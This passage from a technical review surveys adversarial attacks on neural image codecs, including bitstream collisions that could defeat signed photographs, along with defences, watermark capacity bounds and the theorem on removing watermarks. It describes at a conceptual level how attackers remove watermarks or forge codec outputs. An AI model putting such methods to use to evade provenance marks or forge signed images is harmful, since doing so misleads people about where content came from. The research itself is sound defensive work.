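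Robustness rankings can also depend on the measure and the type of attack. For JPEG AI at its high operation point, the variant with the least amplification under VMAF has the most under SSIM. MBT-2018 resisted attacks on picture quality very well but was the most vulnerable codec when the attacker tried to enlarge the file. The theorem about natural outputs can't explain that failure, because file size depends on the encoder.

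Nearly all the successful attacks needed a copy of the codec. Two attacks that relied only on submitting pictures and inspecting the results did negligible damage, even with 10,000 attempts per picture. But anyone can obtain a copy of a public standard, and attacks made for one variant of a codec often worked on its other variants. Image classifiers and depth estimators that used the decoded pictures were mostly unaffected by the damage, while object detectors suffered more.

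The benchmark therefore fits the idea that training for naturalness makes codecs fragile, but doesn't test it. Testing it would require training the same codec with and without a discriminator loss, at the same size and bit rate, and attacking both versions equally hard. If the version trained with the discriminator loss amplified attacks more, that would be evidence for a link, even though the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

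### What defences cost a codec

None of the nine defences in the benchmark requires retraining. Six transform the picture before compression and undo the transformation afterwards. They can, for example, flip, rotate or shift the picture, or try several flips and rotations and keep the best result. The other three use a neural network to clean the picture before compression.

DISCO, one of the cleaning networks, gave the best average protection under VMAF. DiffPure, which cleans with a diffusion model, was the most predictable. On images of 768 × 512 pixels, DISCO took 173 milliseconds and DiffPure took 307, while flipping the image took less than one.

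Cleaning also affects pictures that nobody has attacked. The network can remove real detail or add artefacts, which lowers fidelity and sometimes enlarges the file. Even on attacked pictures, the undefended codec often gave better quality for the same number of bits. Random rotation has a similar problem because it blurs the picture slightly and gives the codec unfamiliar edges to compress. In a separate test on two codecs, rotation was still among the most effective defences, so its value depends on the codec and the measure.

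Bychkov and colleagues found that flipping the picture also worked well as a defense, and suggest that attacks made for the unflipped picture don't carry over to the flipped one. This can protect a codec only from an attacker who doesn't know about the flip, because anyone who does can design the change for the flipped picture and then flip that change back.

### Different pictures with the same file

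A codec can also fail because its encoder reacts too little to differences between images. In *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations*, Madden, Dorje and Li (2025) altered one picture until a neural codec compressed it to the same file as a different picture. The altered picture still looked like the original to a person, but the decoder returned the other one. If a company digitally signs compressed photographs, a forger could swap one photograph for another without invalidating the signature.

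Ordinary gradient steps either stopped short of an exact match or turned the first picture into the second. Madden and colleagues solved this by changing only every third row of pixels, which left the rest of the picture unchanged. The attack needs full access to the codec.

They argue that a larger Lipschitz constant in the encoder would help prevent such collisions, the opposite of the usual advice for robust networks. The intuition is reasonable, since an encoder that reacts strongly to every difference is less likely to give two pictures the same code. But they prove only that a larger constant lowers the minimum distance between colliding pictures, which doesn't rule out collisions between pictures that are far apart.

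One practical defence is to run parts of the codec at lower numerical precision. It was discovered by accident, when an attack stopped working until a low-precision mode on the graphics cards was switched off. The change adds little overhead, and the same picture still always compresses to the same file. However, the defence works by disrupting the attack's search for an exact match, so a search designed for low precision might succeed.

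## How much the quality limit restricts a watermark

The perception-robustness theorem applies to models that restore pictures, not to watermarks. Watermarks have a different limit. If people must not notice the mark, a picture can hold only a limited number of message bits that survive an attack. A watermarking model that falls far short of this limit could be improved, so its trade-off between quality and robustness comes at least partly from its design or training.

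### The information-hiding game

Moulin and O'Sullivan (2003), in *Information-theoretic analysis of information hiding*, described watermarking as a game with two distortion limits. The embedder may change the picture by up to $D_1$ to write a message, and the attacker may then change the marked picture by up to $D_2$ to destroy the message. The capacity is the highest number of message bits per pixel value that the extractor can read reliably when both sides play as well as possible. "Reliably" means the chance of an error approaches zero as the picture gets larger.

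Cohen and Lapidoth (2002), in *The Gaussian Watermarking Game*, solved the game for a simplified picture, whose values are independent and follow a normal distribution. Both limits are mean squared errors, and the attacker knows how the embedder works but not its secret key. If the attacker can only add noise chosen without looking at the marked picture, the capacity is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{D_1}{D_2}\right)$$

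A 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 values. With $D_1 = 4$ (a PSNR of 42.1 dB) and $D_2 = 100$, the capacity is 0.028 bits per value, or about 5,600 bits in total. Lowering $D_1$ to 1 raises the PSNR by 6 dB but reduces the capacity to about 1,400 bits. When the attack is much stronger than the mark, capacity is roughly proportional to the squared error the embedder may use.

An attacker who studies the marked picture does better, and the best attack resembles lossy compression. In the example, that attack lowers the capacity only to about 5,300 bits if the picture's values have a standard deviation of 50 grey levels. With a standard deviation of 12, about 2,000 bits remain. At 8 or below, the capacity is zero, because the attacker can replace the whole picture with flat grey and stay within the limit.

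The normal distribution is also the easiest case for the embedder. Suppose a line drawing contains only two values, and the embedder and attacker may each add a squared error of 1% of the picture's variance. The attacker can round every value to the nearer of the two, so the embedder has to push whole pixels from one value towards the other. This limits the embedder to at most 0.08 bits per value, compared with about half a bit from the formula for normally distributed values. This fits Google's experience that sparse drawings are hard to mark.

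For normally distributed values, giving the extractor the original picture does not raise the capacity, although it may make the system simpler. It matters much more whether the limits apply to every picture or only on average. If they apply only on average, the capacity is zero, because a threat model that limits only the attacker's average distortion lets the attacker destroy some pictures completely. In the example with a standard deviation of 50, the attacker could turn about one picture in 25 into flat grey, leave the rest alone and still meet the average limit of 100, so the error rate could never approach zero.

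### Meta's count of possible marked pictures

The game's squared-error limit excludes some everyday edits. For example, rotating a detailed picture by one degree can cause a huge squared error, although most viewers would not care. *We Can Hide More Bits* (Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) uses a different method that can include such edits. It counts the pictures that lie close enough to the original, since each message needs its own marked picture.

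For a plain mid-grey original with $N$ values, the count gives a capacity of roughly

$$\frac{N}{2}\log_2\big(2\pi e \cdot \text{MSE}\big)\ \text{bits}$$

Without edits or attacks, a 256 × 256 colour picture can carry about 602,000 bits at a PSNR of 42 dB. Raising the required PSNR to 48 dB removes one bit per value, about a third of the capacity, and still leaves about 407,000 bits. Values at the extremes of black and white can change in only one direction, which removes at most one more bit per value. Petrov and colleagues estimate that keeping marked versions of different originals distinct reduces the capacity by only about another 10,000 bits.

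They then counted the marked pictures that remain distinct after an edit such as a rotation, a crop or a simplified, linear version of JPEG compression. Their main estimate is that almost 100,000 bits remain even after the harshest crop, but it is a heuristic and can be too high or too low. A much more cautious calculation gives 904 bits after that crop, 14,676 after a 30-degree rotation and 26,757 after simplified JPEG at quality 10.

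For harsh crops, only the heuristic estimate puts models orders of magnitude below the limit. The cautious estimate is 904 bits, which is 3.5 times Pixel Seal's 256-bit message. For rotation and compression, even the cautious estimates are more than 50 times the size of that message. Both sets of estimates are scaled up from 16 × 16 pictures. Each estimate also covers a single edit, whereas a working extractor has to handle combinations of edits without information about which ones people have made.

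### Where Video Seal falls short

To test whether the bounds were realistic, Petrov and colleagues retrained Video Seal on one plain grey picture. They removed all simulated edits and kept squared error as the only quality loss. The model therefore didn't have to hide a mark in varied photographs or make it survive edits. They compared the retrained model with a linear model, which has one layer each for the embedder and extractor, and with a rule written by hand.

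| System | Message length | PSNR | Bit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video Seal | 512 bits | 51.5 dB | 100% |
| Video Seal | 1,024 bits | 40.1 dB | 89.6% |
| Linear model | 1,024 bits | 44.3 dB | 100% |
| Linear model | 2,048 bits | 40.4 dB | 100% |
| Video Seal trained at 32 × 32 pixels, 64 tiles | 32,768 bits | 41.7 dB | 100% |
| Handwritten rule | 456,509 bits | 42.0 dB | 100% |

The handwritten rule changes each value by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 grey levels. These five choices encode $\log_2 5$, or 2.32, bits per value, and the PSNR stays just above 42 dB even if every value changes by 2. The extractor reads the message by subtracting the known grey. A simple method can therefore come close to the count, but this one would be useless as a watermark because an edit that changed the values by one level would corrupt the message.

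A version of Video Seal trained on pictures of 32 × 32 pixels learned to embed 512 bits, the same number as the full-size model, which had 64 times as many pixels. Filling a full-size picture with 64 such tiles, each with its own message, gives 32,768 bits. Training the full-size model therefore left most of the picture's capacity unused.

The test used no edits or varied photographs, so they can't explain this failure. Nor can the PSNR limit, since the linear model carried twice as many bits at about the same PSNR. Petrov and colleagues blame the architecture, which has to learn to pass a message through almost unchanged, a task that is difficult for deep networks. Training settings may also have contributed. Petrov and colleagues tried three learning rates and three quality weights for Video Seal, and gave the linear model larger quality weights. Video Seal might have learned 1,024 bits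 with better settings, but then the obstacle would still have been training rather than the quality limit.

### Chunky Seal

Petrov and colleagues also trained a larger version of Video Seal, called Chunky Seal, on photographs with the usual simulated edits. It writes 1,024 bits instead of 256. Its embedder has 1,023 million parameters, up from 11 million in Video Seal, and its extractor has 774 million, up from 33 million. It marks all three colour channels instead of only brightness.

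| Measure | Chunky Seal, 1,024 bits | Video Seal, 256 bits |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR (higher is better) | 45.3 dB | 44.4 dB |
| SSIM (higher) | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| LPIPS (lower) | 0.0085 | 0.0019 |
| Bit accuracy, all edits | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| Bit accuracy, JPEG at quality 50–80 | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Bit accuracy, crops | 98.3% | 98.0% |

A message four times as long did not require a lower PSNR or much lower accuracy. The LPIPS was more than four times as high, though Petrov and colleagues call it "only slightly higher". Without a viewing test, it is unclear whether people would notice the difference. The edits were mild, with rotations of at most 10 degrees and crops that kept at least 77% of the picture.

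In principle, developers could use the extra capacity to send a 256-bit message four times for more robustness, or to spread it more thinly for better quality. Chunky Seal does not yet show that this works well. Abud and colleagues found it no more robust than 256-bit models in WARP. The model's size also makes it slow, which would be a serious problem for a service that marks billions of pictures.

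### What the PSNR bound leaves out

Because the count uses only a PSNR floor, it includes pictures with an obvious mark, such as a square in a clear sky. These hardly affect the total, because nearly all the pictures counted differ from the original by faint, evenly spread noise. But marks that survive cropping and compression are fewer and more structured. Petrov and colleagues did not calculate how many of those would be invisible. The floor can also exclude changes that nobody would notice, since shifting a detailed photograph by one pixel may greatly lower its PSNR. The number of invisible marks could therefore be lower or higher than the bound.

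The count also leaves out attackers, because it assumes the edit is fixed in advance. Cohen and Lapidoth include an attacker who adapts to the marked picture, but only within a squared-error limit. Regeneration attacks can exceed that limit, so capacity at a given PSNR doesn't guarantee that a watermark will survive them.

### The impossibility theorem

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) limits how much quality an attack may remove, rather than how far it may move the output from the marked version. The paper calls a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without a significant loss of quality, and weak if it resists only a stated set of changes. Quality here means how well the output answers the user's prompt. For example, a student who wants to hide that a model wrote an essay can hand in a very different essay, as long as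 it would get the same grade.

The theorem makes two main assumptions about the attacker:

- The attacker can judge whether any output is at least as good as the marked one.
- The attacker can make random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes can lead from one good output to practically any other within a practical number of steps.

If both assumptions hold, an efficient attacker can almost always obtain an unmarked output of at least equal quality, without the secret key or any knowledge of the watermarking method. This follows from the need for few false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags one output in a million, nearly all good outputs must count as unmarked, so an attacker who can move freely among good outputs will almost certainly end with an unmarked one.

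The theorem is compatible with the positive capacities above, because those calculations keep the attacker close to the marked picture. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a watermark may resist an attacker who must stay within a fixed distance, but they do not study that case. Unlike the argument about a perfect audio codec, their theorem doesn't require the attacked version to seem identical to the marked one. It matters most for a stock illustration that another illustration could replace, and less for a news photograph, because a different photograph of equal quality would not show the same event.

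Zhang and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that checking an output is usually no harder than producing it, and that a generator can often rate its own outputs. They expect this to become easier as models improve. They defend the second by pointing out that the embedder, like the attacker, needs many good outputs to choose from. If a prompt has only one correct answer, neither of them can vary it.

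In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions on text. To test the second, they altered watermarked texts up to 1,000 times and asked language models which of two starting texts each result came from. The models identified the correct one in all 4,555 tests, though the hardest cases needed a stronger model. The changes therefore did not move freely through the space of good texts, which the proof requires them to do.

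This is good evidence that the proof's guarantee doesn't hold within the number of changes tested, but weaker evidence that the watermark survives, because a story can keep its plot after losing the word choices that carry the mark. In the same study, attacks removed the mark in 26% of cases on average, although the texts' origins were still recognisable.

To test the first assumption, Harel-Canada and colleagues collected 795 human judgments of altered texts. The best automatic judge, a version of GPT-4o, scored 77% on F1, a measure that penalises both false approvals and false rejections. When people checked the quality of the attacked texts, the attacks' average success rate fell from 26% to about 10%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may satisfy this assumption better.

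The result could be different for images. Hong and colleagues found that preference models often miss artefacts, so an attacker who relies on an automatic judge of images may run into proxy exploitation. However, Zhang and colleagues report removing two image watermarks with only minor loss of quality, and WARP's regeneration attacks defeated most watermarks added to finished images. Strong watermarking of replaceable images therefore looks very difficult, though not because of any limit on PSNR.

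### Watermarks placed during generation

A generator can produce a picture with the watermark already in it instead of altering a finished one. Many image generators start with random noise drawn from a normal distribution and turn it into a picture step by step. According to Abud and colleagues, Gaussian Shading writes its message into this starting noise without changing the noise's distribution.

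In a simple version, a message bit of 1 makes the generator draw a noise value from the upper half of the normal distribution, and a 0 makes it draw from the lower half. The software first scrambles the bits with a secret key, so that ones and zeros are equally likely. The noise and the pictures therefore follow the same distributions as they would without a watermark. To read the message, the detector runs the generation process approximately backwards to estimate the starting noise, then checks which half each value came from.

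Repeating each bit across many noise values protects it from errors. Suppose the noise has 16,384 values and the message has 256 bits, so each bit controls 64 values. If an edit makes the detector misread 30% of the values independently, a majority vote among each bit's 64 values still gets about 99.96% of the bits right. Real edits often damage neighbouring values together, which makes the vote less reliable.

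Adding the watermark during generation changes the quality requirement. A user who asks for a picture of a cat receives one that the unmarked generator could equally well have produced. There is no unmarked original for it to match, so PSNR and LPIPS do not apply. The right comparison is between the distributions of marked and unmarked pictures, as in Blau and Michaeli's definition of naturalness. If the two distributions are identical, the mark does not reduce quality on average, though the pictures can still be bad if the generator is bad.

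The guarantee depends on how the service uses its keys. If every picture has the same key and message, each noise value always comes from the same half of the distribution. An observer couldn't detect this from one picture, but might from a large collection, which would be less varied than it should be. Using a new key for each picture avoids this, but the service then has to store the keys and work out which one to try.

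Undetectable watermarks address this problem with a pseudorandom code, which turns a message into a long string of bits that looks random to anyone without the key. The code can produce a different string for every picture. With the key, the detector can recover the message even if some bits are wrong. Under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, no efficient test can distinguish marked pictures from unmarked ones without the key, even with a large collection. This also protects quality, because any efficient quality test that consistently scored unmarked pictures higher would reveal the watermark. However, the code can't use simple repetition to correct errors, since repeated bits would form a detectable pattern, so it usually gives a message of the same length less protection against damage.

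Preserving the distribution of a model's outputs protects their quality but doesn't make a watermark robust. *Watermarks in the Sand* tests an attack on EXP, a text watermark that preserves this distribution when averaged over its random key. Before the attack, the chance of seeing an equally strong signal in unmarked text was below 0.02%. After the attack, it was 31%, too high to count as evidence of a watermark. GPT-4 rated the attacked texts only slightly worse than the originals, with an average score of −0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1.

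For images, WARP found that marks placed during generation survived regeneration much better than marks added afterwards. The marks placed during generation used several designs, so this result can't show that they survived because they preserved the distribution. Among these designs, TreeRing puts a structured pattern into the starting noise, while Stable Signature fine-tunes part of the generator so that its pictures carry a mark. Stable Signature was one of the two image watermarks that Zhang and colleagues removed. Abud and colleagues cite evidence that shifting a picture by a few pixels can remove marks such as TreeRing, so surviving regeneration doesn't guarantee resistance to simpler edits.

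Running a generator backwards usually takes many passes through a large network, while an ordinary extractor needs one. This would be expensive for a service on the scale of Google's. Detection may also require guessing the prompt and settings, which adds errors to the estimate of the noise. The method can't mark a photograph that already exists, and anyone who runs an open generator on their own computer can replace the marked noise with random noise.
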